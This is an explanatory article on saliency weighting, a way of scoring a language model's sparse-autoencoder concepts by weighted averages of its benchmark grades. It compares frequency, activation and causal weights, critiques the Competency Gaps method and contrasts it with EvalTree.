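# Saliency Weighting: Relating a Model's Errors to Its Internal Concepts

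## Item scores, internal concepts and weights

Saliency weighting is a method for finding what a language model gets wrong. It uses the grade of each answer on a test and a measurement of which concepts were active inside the model while it worked on each question. Each concept's score is an average of the grades, weighted by how involved the concept was in each answer. A concept with a low score is a candidate weakness. However, involvement can be defined in several ways, and the choice of definition can change whether a concept appears to be a weakness or a strength on the same data.

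Developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and usually publish each result as a single accuracy score. A common complaint is that this score doesn't show where the errors are. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer et al., 2025) cites a case from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, where an overall score of 54% covered topic scores from 27% to 74%. Topic labels help, but somebody has to write them in advance, and they are coarse. If a model struggles with problems involving dates, and those problems are scattered across algebra and geometry, a breakdown by those topics won't reveal the weakness. Saliency weighting addresses this by taking its categories from inside the model.

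An item is one test question together with the model's answer to it. The item score m(i) is the grade of item i, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). Many benchmarks use only 0 and 1, but a program that passes three of five tests could score 0.6.

### From internal states to concepts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state. The single numbers are hard to interpret. Many of them respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model stores more features than it has numbers and spreads each feature over a combination of them, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. Its basic form, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*,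 write it, has two steps and a training objective:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the internal state at one token. The encoder (first line) turns it into a much longer list h, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder (second line) rebuilds the state as x̂ by adding up directions, the columns of W_D, each multiplied by its entry in h. Training reduces both the error of the rebuilt state and the sum of the entries in h, and reducing that sum forces most entries to zero. The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The result is a dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at any one token. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues tested had from a few thousand to a million directions.

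Each direction in the dictionary is a concept, and its entry in h is the concept's activation at that token. (Papers also call the concept a "latent" or a "feature".) An analyst can average over an item's tokens to get one activation for the whole item. Training selects directions that help rebuild internal states with few of them active at once. It does not require the directions to be meaningful, but researchers have found that they often match something a person would recognise. An SAE covers only one layer, and it never rebuilds the state perfectly. If the dictionary has no direction for some skill, no weighting will give that skill a score.

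### How concepts get their labels

The directions come without names. To label one, an analyst usually collects texts on which the concept is active and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. The label's score is the model's accuracy at predicting, from that description alone, which new texts will activate the concept.

Labelling pipelines differ mostly in the evidence they give the labelling model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supplies ten texts that activate the concept and ten that do not. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) adds the words that the concept's direction makes more or less likely in the model's output, because the most strongly activating texts tend to be so similar that the labelling model focuses on their surface wording. It also lets the labelling model answer "Uninterpretable", which seems wise.

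A label with a high grade can still mislead, for example because it fits many concepts equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, re-examined 722 concepts that human experts had labelled in two small models and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other concept. Of the 722, 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The concepts come from many layers, so an analysis of one SAE at one layer should find fewer duplicate labels. McCann expects machine-written labels to be shared at least as often as human ones, but has not tested this.

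A concept can also fail to activate on text that clearly fits its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a given concept, and counted how often the concept activated. Of 1,347 concepts with label grades of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. That is a small minority, but only 2,061 of the 10,000 concepts they sampled were common and stable enough to test.

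One known cause is absorption, in which a specific concept activates in place of a more general one. If the dictionary contains both "pig" and "mammal", the sparsity penalty favors leaving "mammal" off whenever "pig" is on, because this uses one fewer activation. The "mammal" concept then gives zero weight to every question about pigs. Its score therefore describes a direction in the model that only loosely matches the subject named by its label.

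### The weighted average

Let w(c,i) be the weight of item i for concept c, a number that is zero or positive. The score of the concept is

S(c) = Σ w(c,i)·m(i) / Σ w(c,i)

with both sums running over all items. Multiplying every weight by ten changes nothing, because the factor cancels. If all the weights are zero the score does not exist.

The formula does not specify how to set the weights, and four methods are in use. Frequency weighting gives weight 1 to every item on which the concept is active and 0 to the rest. Activation weighting uses the activation itself, as Bohacek and colleagues do in their Competency Gaps method. Causal weighting uses how much changing the concept would change the model's output on the item. Diagnostic weighting uses how well an item or a concept separates failures from successes, or one concept from others.

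An invented example shows how much these can differ. A model answers four questions and gets only the last one wrong. A concept labelled "dates" is weakly active on the third question, which is about a treaty, and three times as active on the fourth, which is about a number of days. Removing the concept would make the model lose its correct answer about the treaty. It wouldn't change the wrong answer about the days, because the mistake is in the subtraction.

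| Item | Item score | Frequency weight | Activation weight | Causal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Peru | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year of the Treaty of Utrecht | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Days from 3 March to 19 May | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0.75 (unweighted) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Depending on the weights used, "dates" appears as a weakness, a worse weakness, or a perfect record, and all three figures are arithmetically correct. Diagnostic weights have no column because they depend on the item scores, so the concept's activity alone is not enough to compute them.

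### What weighting does to an average

A short piece of algebra shows exactly what the weights contribute. Write w̄ and m̄ for the plain averages of the weights and the item scores over all N items. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N gives

S(c) = average of (w·m) / w̄

The covariance of two quantities, which is positive when they rise and fall together, equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average of w·m is therefore w̄·m̄ + Cov(w,m), and substituting this gives

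S(c) = m̄ + Cov(w,m) / w̄

A concept's score is the overall average item score plus a correction, which is the covariance between the weights and the item scores divided by the average weight. In the table, activation weighting has w̄ = 1 and a covariance of −0.5, so the concept's score is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

The identity needs no statistical assumptions, and other fields have long used it. In evolutionary biology, it is part of the Price equation, where the weights are fitnesses and the correction is the change in a trait's average due to selection. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) notes that infinitely many patterns produce the same correction. Likewise, one heavily weighted failure can give the same concept score as twenty lightly weighted ones, so a low score does not identify which items to read.

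Under activation weighting, a concept that is equally active on every item scores exactly the overall average, because the covariance of a constant with anything is zero. The concept would get this score even if it were damaging every answer the model gives.

Anything that makes the weights correlate with the item scores will change the result, even if the concept has nothing to do with the errors. Difficulty is the most obvious example. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easy half of a benchmark right and 50% of the hard half. Suppose also that a concept is three times as active on the hard half but has no relation to success within either half. The overall average is 70%, but the concept scores (0.9 + 3 × 0.5)/4, or 60%, only because it is more active on hard questions. Bohacek and colleagues call this the "hard-question confound" and acknowledge that their method does not control for it.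 Length, language and question format can distort the score in the same way.

For frequency weighting, survey statisticians have a more telling version of the identity, because a 0/1 weight works like a record of who answered a survey. In the form that *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) gives, the gap between the weighted and the overall average is

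correlation × √((N − n)/n) × standard deviation of the item scores

where n is the number of items on which the concept is active. Take 1,000 items, an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of −0.05 between the concept's presence and success. A concept active on 500 items then scores about 2 points below average. A concept active on 10 items scores about 23 points below. Correlations of that size turn up easily by chance when a dictionary holds tens of thousands of concepts, and so a raw ranking will tend to collect rare concepts at both ends.

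### Three questions that one score cannot answer

People who look at a low concept score usually want to know how well the model does when the concept is present, whether the concept changed the answer, or whether changing the concept would reduce errors.

Frequency and activation weights address the question about performance and can be computed from the record of a single test run. To learn whether the concept changed an answer, an analyst has to intervene, for instance by ablation, in which the analyst removes the concept from the internal state by setting it to zero or to its average, then reruns the model. A gradient calculation can estimate the result with less computation. To answer the question about errors, someone must also grade the new answers, including those to questions that the model had right before.

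Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which observing a model's concepts and intervening on them lead to different conclusions. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked concepts by how closely their activations track the model's output. Ablating the top-ranked concept barely changed that probability, while ablating the concept ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact, so it shows that such a mismatch can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

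Their general argument does not depend on it. Ordinary prompts show how a model behaves only in the internal states those prompts produce, while an intervention can put the model in a state that no prompt has produced. Two models could behave identically in every observed state and still respond differently to the intervention. Without assumptions that rule this out, no statistic computed from observed activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of the intervention's effect.

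Ablating a concept can have a large effect on a model's answers without reducing its errors. It may replace one wrong answer with another, or correct five items and break eight. A concept that was inactive on an item cannot have contributed to the error there, and ablating it does nothing, but adding its direction to the internal state (steering) might supply what the model was missing.

### The word "saliency"

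The term comes from research on image recognition, where its meaning was closer to the causal question. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on a network's score for a class such as "dog". They computed how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and drew the magnitudes as an image called a saliency map. *SmoothGrad* (2017) calls these images "sensitivity maps", which is a more exact name, and says they are noisy and only roughly match the regions a person would pick out.

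Later methods moved from the pixels to the inside of the network. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes one of these, Grad-CAM, which works on channels, the internal maps that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM computes how sensitive the class score is to each channel, then adds up the channels using these sensitivities as weights. Each channel's contribution therefore depends on both how active it is and how sensitive the score is to it.

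Bohacek and colleagues compute "saliency-weighted" performance scores using only activations as weights, without gradients. For an image, this would be like ranking pixels by brightness, even though a bright pixel may have no influence on the class score and a black one may have a great deal. "Saliency" can thus refer to a concept's activation, the output's sensitivity to it, or the estimated effect of removing it, and two "saliency-weighted" scores are comparable only if they use the same meaning.

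## Weighting by how often and how strongly a concept is active

Frequency weighting classifies a concept as active or inactive on each item, then scores it by the model's accuracy on the items where it was active. If a "dates" concept is active on 40 items and the model answers 26 of them correctly, the score is 0.65. Because each of these items counts once, an analyst can use the usual standard error, here about 7.5 percentage points, and standard tests for proportions.

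### What counts as active

A ReLU encoder sets most activations to exactly zero, so a concept could be called active on an item if it has a positive activation at any token. This rule makes concepts more likely to count as active on long items. If a concept activates at random on one token in 500, it will count as active on about 10% of 50-token items and 86% of 1,000-token items. If the long items are also harder, the concept will look like a weakness even though its activations are random.

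A higher threshold removes faint activations, but its value is arbitrary, and concepts differ in scale. A cutoff of 5 would keep much of the activity of a concept that often reaches 40 but remove all activity of one that never exceeds 3. An analyst can instead set a separate cutoff for each concept, for example at a tenth of its highest activation. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) describes keeping only the N largest activations at each token, setting the rest to zero, and then summing over the tokens. This method can remove a concept from an item because other concepts were stronger at the same tokens.

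The choice of threshold can change whether a model appears strong or weak on a concept. Suppose a concept has activations of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 2 and 5 on five items, and the model fails only the item with activation 2. Counting every positive activation gives a score of 0.80, a threshold of 1 gives 0.50, and a threshold of 3 gives 1.00.

Activation weighting avoids the cutoff. It gives 0.75 on the same five items, and the three faint activations hardly affect the result. But the analyst has to assume that activation strength is meaningful, since an item with activation 4 counts twice as much as one with activation 2. SAE training doesn't guarantee this, because it sets activations to whatever values best rebuild the internal state with few directions. A handful of very active items can also determine the score, which is harder to notice than a small count.

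### The Competency Gaps method

Bohacek and colleagues use activation weighting in their Competency Gaps method, which they published in December 2025 and revised in June 2026. They run each item through the model, apply an SAE at one layer (layer 19 for Llama 3.1 8B, layer 20 for Gemma 2 2B), and take four averages.

The first is over tokens. If h(c,t) is the activation of concept c at token t, and item i has T tokens, the item's activation is

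a(c,i) = (1/T) Σ h(c,t)

Without the division by T, a long item would count for more than a short one merely because it has more tokens on which the concept could activate.

The second average gives the coverage score, which is the concept's typical activation across a benchmark. Using an average instead of a total keeps a benchmark from seeming to cover a concept well just because it has many items. Coverage does not depend on the item scores, so it describes what the benchmark contains, as represented inside one model. A concept with zero coverage is missing from the benchmark.

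The third is the concept's performance score on one benchmark, which is the weighted average S(c) from the previous section, computed over only that benchmark's items with a(c,i) as the weight. Dividing by the total activation keeps the score between 0 and 1 and prevents a concept from scoring higher just because its activations are large.

Finally, the method averages a concept's performance scores over the benchmarks, so that a benchmark with 10,000 items doesn't count for more than one with 500. But a benchmark where the concept is barely active then counts as much as one where it is very active. Suppose a concept has a total activation of 500 on one benchmark, where its score is 0.9, and a total activation of 1 on another, where its score is 0.2. The plain average is 0.55, although pooling all the items would give 0.90. A concept that appears only in hard benchmarks will also score lower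 than one that appears only in easy benchmarks, even if neither is related to success within a benchmark. For some of their lists, Bohacek and colleagues therefore add a frequency requirement to the activation weights, keeping only concepts that are active in at least five benchmarks, with at least 50 supporting items.

The choice of tokens also affects what the weights mean. An additional analysis of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, used activations from both the prompt and the model's response. Activations on a prompt describe the question, but those on a response can be a symptom of the error. For example, a concept for repetitive text will be highly active on an answer that has degenerated into repetition, so its low score is little help in identifying which questions are difficult.

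The first version called the results "saliency-weighted" performance scores, and according to the project's website, the weighting focuses on concepts "most relevant to the model's decision-making process". Activations alone do not measure this kind of relevance. Bohacek and colleagues say they use the activations only for attribution, which means assigning item scores to concepts. The abstract they published at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference no longer uses the word "saliency".

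### Strong and weak concepts

The method was applied to five open models with two to eight billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model. The ten main benchmarks cover factual questions, mathematics, logical and social reasoning, and bias.

Llama's strongest concepts concern programming and helpfulness, such as "Iteration or traversal through sequences in programming" and "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best". Its weakest include "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests", "Historical date and time period formatting", and concepts for palindromes, addition and intuitive understanding. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that models do well on concepts related to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and badly on their opposites,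 such as refusing and setting boundaries.

The scores don't establish that conclusion. An item score records whether the model answered the benchmark question correctly. In most of these benchmarks the correct answer is not a refusal, so a refusal concept's score mainly reflects the model's accuracy on questions that activated that concept. Those questions might touch on sensitive subjects and be hard for other reasons. Testing whether the model is bad at refusing would require items where refusing is the correct answer.

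The results for the DeepSeek model are easier to interpret. It scores well on concepts for variables, LaTeX formulas and the word "Alternatively", which introduces a new line of reasoning, and poorly on multi-digit numbers and boxed numerical answers. This would fit a model that has learned what mathematical solutions look like but makes arithmetic mistakes. But hard problems may contain bigger numbers, so the hard-question confound could produce the same pattern.

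Llama, Gemma and Qwen are all weak on concepts related to time, though "Months of the year" is among Mistral's best concepts. Other weak concepts are difficult to interpret as skills, so it is hard to know what a developer should do about them. For example, Qwen's weakest concepts include "truth" and "prepositions" on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and "Punctuation" on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

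Many of the scores are for concepts with no obvious connection to the benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues asked a language model to judge, for each of 45,199 of Llama's concepts, whether its activation could plausibly help or hurt accuracy on each benchmark. It selected 11.2% of them for MATH and 4.9% for WinoGrande, which tests pronoun resolution. Ranking only these concepts would make the list shorter and easier to read, but it would also exclude weaknesses that nobody would have thought of, and finding those is one of the main reasons to use an SAE.

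### Gaps in the benchmarks

Most concepts have low coverage across the suite, but a few have very high coverage. For Llama, 314 concepts (less than 1% of the dictionary) are missing from all the benchmarks. Several of these concern discussion of the AI itself or the limits of role-play. Each benchmark misses at least 30% of the concepts. Some concepts, including one for English Premier League football and another that marks the start of a new topic, are prominent for accidental reasons.

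Coverage gaps are easier to verify than performance gaps, because anyone can search the benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues found that concepts for Cuba and military conflict almost never occurred together in MMLU, and neither did those for historical events and the Middle East. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that MMLU has no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring. In SWE-Bench, "compilation" and "computer security" had low coverage, and none of its twelve source repositories is a compiler or a security project.

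A concept's absence from a benchmark is not always a defect. AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, has no coverage of the concept "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence", but a question can require careful assessment of evidence without activating a concept that responds to text about assessing evidence.

### Tests of stability

The main robustness test was to repeat the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the items in every benchmark. For Llama, the standard deviation across these runs was 0.014 for performance scores and 0.025 for coverage scores. For Gemma, the figures were 0.012 and 0.011.

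These numbers understate the uncertainty, because any two of the runs share most of their items. For a plain average of N items whose scores have variance σ², the variance between random 80% subsets is

(σ² / 0.8N) × (1 − 0.8) = σ² / 4N

An entirely new benchmark of the original size would give a variance of σ²/N, four times as large, so the standard deviation would double. The 0.014 therefore corresponds to an uncertainty of roughly 0.03. This is still small, but it is an overall figure, and the scores of rare concepts can be much less stable.

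Leaving out items at random preserves whatever made the weights correlate with the item scores, so a concept that is most active on hard questions will get a low score in nearly every subset. The test shows that the scores do not depend on a few items, but it does not show whether the concept caused the errors.

In a second test, Bohacek and colleagues took the 100 best-performing concepts and removed the 100 items on which these concepts were most active. The median performance score fell by 0.6% for Llama and 0.8% for Gemma. When they did the same for the 100 worst-performing concepts, the score rose by 1.3% for Llama and 0.5% for Gemma. Removing less than 1% of the data thus changed the scores predictably, and they take this as a sign that the method finds meaningful information.

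However, the directions of these changes follow almost automatically from how the concepts were chosen. A concept scores well if the model answered its most heavily weighted items correctly, so removing those items removes mostly correct answers and lowers the average. The sizes of the changes are also unsurprising. If a model has 50% accuracy and an analyst deletes 1% of the items, all of which the model answered correctly, accuracy falls by about half a percentage point whatever the concepts represent. A more informative test would compare the change with the effect of deleting an equal number of correct answers chosen at random.

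In the third test, they replaced the SAE, scoring Llama's answers again with activations from Gemma and Gemma's own SAE. The medians and themes were similar. Legal and programming concepts were near the top under both SAEs, and mathematical and time-related concepts were near the bottom. The comparison relies on reading the labels of selected concepts because the two dictionaries have no concepts in common to match directly. The test is relevant to the concern that retraining an SAE may produce a different dictionary.

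The same result is also the clearest evidence that the scores are not causal. Gemma had no part in producing Llama's answers, so its activations cannot have caused Llama's mistakes. If they still give much the same results, the scores must mostly reflect what the questions are about. That information is useful, and an analyst can get it for a model that has no SAE of its own. But it suggests that a good set of topic labels might give much of the same information.

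### Comparisons with other tools

Bohacek and colleagues also compared their results with garak, which probes models for safety and security failures, and AutoDetect, in which language models write and grade new questions to find weaknesses. AutoDetect found Llama weak in 43 of 116 categories. After a language model matched the categories to SAE concepts, Competency Gaps flagged 42 of the 43.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the method also flagged 73 categories in which AutoDetect had found no weakness, for a total of 115 out of 116. For Gemma it flagged all 116. A method that flags nearly every category will recover nearly any list of weaknesses. The extra 73 could be real problems that AutoDetect missed or false alarms, and the comparison does not show which are which. Outside AutoDetect's categories, the method flagged more than 10,000 gaps in Gemma, whose dictionary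 has only about 16,000 concepts. With so many gaps, the label is too broad to show where to look, and the ranking of concepts is more useful.

They ran one experiment on a flagged weakness. Qwen had a low score for "Foreign languages, names", so they wrote a logic question about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. Qwen answered correctly 80% of the time without names and 30% of the time with them. Because the experiment changed the prompt directly, it gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Still, it used a single question, and a gap of at least this size would appear by chance about 7% of the time if the names made no difference (by Fisher's exact test). It also compared foreign names only with no names, so a version with two English names would be needed to show that the foreignness matters. And because it altered the text and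 not the model's internal state, it cannot show that the effect came through this particular concept.

### When one token decides the answer

Averaging over tokens works well for concepts that persist through a text, such as its language or subject, but badly for a concept that is active once, at the word on which the answer depends, such as "not" in "Which of these is not a mammal?" If that question follows a long passage, the average spreads the single activation over hundreds of tokens, and the item gets almost no weight.

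Suppose a "negation" concept reaches an activation of 10 on the word "not" in a 20-token question and again in a 200-token question. In a third question, also of 200 tokens, it has an activation of 0.5 on half of the tokens, for no important reason. The model overlooks the "not" in the second question and gets the other two right. The table shows the weights if the analyst takes the sum, the average or the maximum over tokens.

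| Item | Item score | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question with one "not" | 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Long question with one "not" | 0 | 10 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Long item with faint activation | 1 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Concept score** | | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

Averaging makes negation look like a strength, although the model missed one of the only two negations in its inputs. Summing removes the penalty for length but still gives faint activations most of the weight, so negation shows up as a weakness only with the maximum.

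Researchers in image recognition faced this problem before SAEs became common. *Selective Deep Convolutional Features for Image Retrieval* (2017) observes that averaging dilutes a feature's strong responses because it includes the many positions where the feature is inactive. It prefers the maximum, but warns that this works only when features are sparse. *From BoW to CNN* (2018), a survey of texture recognition, cites a theoretical analysis by Boureau and colleagues suggesting that the maximum may suit sparse features well. SAE activations are sparse by design, so by this argument the maximum should suit them.

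For text, however, *Latent Terms* (2026) uses SAE activations to search for documents and finds that the maximum performs slightly but consistently worse than the sum. The suggested explanation is that the maximum discards repeated weak activations, which contain useful evidence. This makes sense for search, where a document that mentions a subject ten times is probably more relevant than one that mentions it once. Finding errors is different, because a single word can decide whether an answer is right. Even so, one stray high activation can distort the maximum, and a long text is more likely to contain one.

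An analyst could compute the scores with both the average and the maximum, then read the items behind any concept for which the two give conflicting results. Bohacek and colleagues list per-token activations as a possible extension of their method, along with an automated check of how much the results depend on the choice of layer.

### Topic labels and capability trees

The older alternative groups the questions by what they test, without looking inside the model. This is frequency weighting with labels from a person or a language model in place of SAE concepts. The simplest version uses a single list of categories. QualEval, for example, has a language model propose a fixed number of capabilities, such as 20, and assigns every question to some of them. A fixed list tends to be either too broad to locate a problem or too detailed to read.

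*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a hierarchy. A language model describes the capability that each question requires. An embedding model converts the descriptions to lists of numbers, and a clustering algorithm uses these to divide the questions into groups, then into smaller groups, until each question is in its own group. A language model then names every larger group from the names of its subgroups.

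EvalTree finds weaknesses by starting with the whole benchmark and working down through smaller groups. At each group it applies a binomial test for whether accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user chose. It ignores groups that are too small, and reports a group only if that group and all its sufficiently large subgroups are significantly below the threshold. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic operations, EvalTree does not report "algebra" as a whole and instead checks its subgroups. The procedure does not correct for running many tests, so the stated significance level does not apply to the full list of reported groups.

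Zeng and colleagues tested whether the reported weaknesses were real. They divided the questions in two, looked for weaknesses in one part, and measured accuracy on matching questions in the other. On MATH and on a set of user conversations, performance was lower in the areas EvalTree identified than in those QualEval or TextDiff identified. (TextDiff prompts a language model to describe the difference between samples of failed and successful items.) They generated artificial results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses, and EvalTree recovered these more accurately than the other two methods for most lengths of the weakness list. They also used the reported weaknesses to choose training data for Llama 3.1 8B, which raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as choosing data for mathematical reasoning in general.

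When weaknesses are planted, the right answer is known, so the test can expose false alarms that the comparison with AutoDetect cannot. The same test would work for activation weighting. An analyst could lower the scores on questions about one subject and check whether the matching concepts fall to the bottom of the ranking.

The two approaches find different kinds of weakness. Bohacek and colleagues ran EvalTree on the DeepSeek model's MATH answers and found weaknesses in polynomial roots, matrix transformations and systems of linear equations. Competency Gaps, which used all the benchmarks together, reported multi-digit numbers and boxed answers. EvalTree's topics are familiar from maths teaching, but difficulty with multi-digit numbers could affect all three without appearing as a topic of its own. SAE concepts also allow comparisons between benchmarks, while EvalTree builds a separate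 tree for each one. However, the groups that EvalTree reports never overlap, while one difficult question can lower the scores of many SAE concepts.

Neither approach can correct bad grades. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, they found a group of questions about ethical and sensitive communication on which two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the prompts in that group were toxic requests, and voters had tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. In the Competency Gaps analysis, Llama's weakest concepts on Chatbot Arena include "Password-related security discussions and requests", perhaps partly because voters disliked being refused.

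## Weighting by the concept's effect on the answer

A causal weight measures how much the model's output on an item would change if the concept were absent, whereas frequency and activation weights measure how present the concept was, whether or not the model used it. To compute a causal weight, an analyst has to decide what to measure in the output, what to replace the concept with, at which tokens to replace it, and how to add up the results.

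### What to measure

Analysts need a smooth stand-in for the item score when measuring a concept's effect, because on most benchmarks the score is 0 or 1 and changes only if the answer flips. Suppose the model's logit for the correct answer exceeds its logit for the best wrong one by 2, and a concept contributes 1.2 of that lead. Removing the concept leaves the answer correct, so the item score doesn't change and the concept appears to have no effect. The problem is worse for gradients. A very small change to the internal state almost never flips an answer, so the gradient of a 0/1 score is zero nearly everywhere.

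The margin (the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers) is the closest substitute, because its sign shows whether the model ranks the correct answer first. Other options are the log-probability of the answer the model gave and the loss, which is the negative log-probability of either the reference answer or the model's own.

The wrong answer's log-probability and its margin against the correct answer can lead to different conclusions about a concept. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of France, a model gives "Lyon" a logit of 6, "Paris" 5 and "the" 4, and other words are negligible. A concept for cities contributes 1 to the logit of each city. Removing it lowers the probability of "Lyon" from 67% to 58% but leaves the margin at −1. Judged by log-probability, the concept supported the wrong answer, but the unchanged margin shows that it did not affect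 the choice between the two cities. The margin is usually better for explaining errors, but the analyst should choose the wrong answer in advance, because removing the concept may change which wrong answer has the highest logit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a logit difference depends on this choice, which may be arbitrary if several answers are plausible. They mostly use log-probability instead.

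A long answer has no single best wrong alternative, so the loss on the whole text is more practical. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use it to compare failed completions with acceptable ones. They suggest applying it to text the model generated, because the aim is to find which concepts caused that text. The choice of text also determines what the sign means. When removing a concept raises the loss, the concept supported the mistake if the text is the model's own wrong answer, but was helping if the text is the reference answer.

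The target can be another concept instead of an answer. *Sparse feature circuits*, the networks of interacting concepts described below, can explain either one, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses the activation of a later concept as its target. In error analysis, this could help trace a harmful concept back to the earlier ones that activated it.

### What to put in the concept's place

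Ablation edits the internal state at a token and lets the model compute the rest as usual. If x is the state, h the concept's activation and d its direction, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

x′ = x + (r − h)·d

where r is the replacement value. Zero ablation sets r = 0 and takes out the concept's whole contribution. Mean ablation sets r to the concept's average activation over a large set of texts. An analyst can also take r from the same model's run on another prompt, which is a form of activation patching.

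The formula changes only the concept's contribution and keeps everything else in x, including the part that the SAE failed to rebuild. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) treats that remainder as a component with its own effect. In the paper's SAEs, it accounted for 1–15% of the variance of the internal states, which is too much to ignore. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes GradSAE, a method that instead passes the rebuilt state x̂ to the later layers. An analyst who does this should compare the ablated run with an unablated run that also uses x̂. Otherwise the measured effect includes the SAE's error in rebuilding x.

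Zero and mean ablation are nearly the same for a rare concept. For example, a concept that reaches 5 on 1% of tokens and is 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.05. The two methods differ much more for a concept that is active almost everywhere. If a concept for English text stays near 10 throughout a benchmark, setting it to zero puts the model in a state that English text never produces, and its answers may get much worse. Setting it to its mean changes almost nothing. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the model's answer depends on the concept at all, while mean ablation tests whether it depends on how far the concept is from its average on that item.

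Replacing a concept's activation with its value from another prompt allows a more specific test. Marks and colleagues pair "The teacher" with "The teachers" and measure the model's preference for "are" over "is". The prompts differ only in grammatical number, so the replacement tests whether the concept carries that information. Kramár and colleagues pair Barcelona with Beijing in a prompt that asks for a city's country. Benchmark questions rarely come with a paired prompt, so someone has to write one for each question, and the weight depends on what the second prompt changes. For example, pairing a date question with the same question about a different year tests something different from pairing it with a version that has no date.

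### Which tokens, and how to add them up

Activations exist at every token, so the analyst has to decide where to ablate. Ablating only in the question tests how the model's reading of the question affected the answer. Ablating in the answer as well also tests the effect of concepts that arose from the model's own earlier words, some of which may have been wrong.

A concept can be active at one token because of another token. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a concept they called "Despair" that was most active on a patch of floor in the background of a picture. They traced this activation back to a spill of pills. Their method is for images, but language models also move information between positions. Ablating a concept only at the word that seems relevant could therefore miss most of its effect.

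If the effects are small enough to add, the effect of ablating a concept at every token is the sum of its effects at each token. Marks and colleagues use this sum for text without a fixed template, then average over examples. For templates, where each position has the same role in every example, they keep the positions separate. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over the prompt's tokens, as do Shu and colleagues in GradSAE.

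Averaging doesn't change the ranking of concepts within one item, because every concept's total is divided by the same length. But saliency weighting compares items, so the sum is a better causal weight than the average. As with activations, averaging gives long items too little weight. The same total effect would count a tenth as much in a 200-token question as in a 20-token one.

The weights in S(c) can't be negative, so the analyst needs a rule for negative effects. Taking the absolute value of an item's total treats helping and hurting as equal involvement. GradSAE keeps only the concepts with a positive influence on the answer. The analyst could also compute two scores for each concept, one from the items where it supported the given answer and one from those where it opposed it. Under any of these rules, the result can depend on whether the analyst applies the rule before or after summing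 over tokens. If a concept has an effect of +2 at one token and −2 at another, the absolute value of the sum is 0, which describes removing the concept everywhere. The sum of the absolute values is 4, which describes how much the concept did at separate tokens. When Kramár and colleagues average over prompts, they first take the absolute value for each prompt so that opposite effects on different prompts don't cancel.

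### Estimating the effect with a gradient

Ablating every concept takes one forward pass per concept per item. If 2,000 concepts are active in a typical item, a benchmark of 1,000 items needs 2 million forward passes, and ablating each token separately multiplies that number further. Mean ablation also requires a pass for each inactive concept, because the mean is not exactly zero, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically work with dictionaries of 2 million concepts.

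Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed and named, replaces these runs with a linear estimate. Kramár and colleagues note that researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune.

Take the version that Dupre la Tour and Mossing use. Let a be the model's internal state at one token, and let L(a) be the loss on the completion as a function of that state, with everything else fixed. The gradient g is a list of numbers showing how fast the loss rises as each entry of a increases. If the analyst moves the state a small distance s along the concept's direction d, the loss changes according to

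L(a + s·d) ≈ L(a) + s(g·d)

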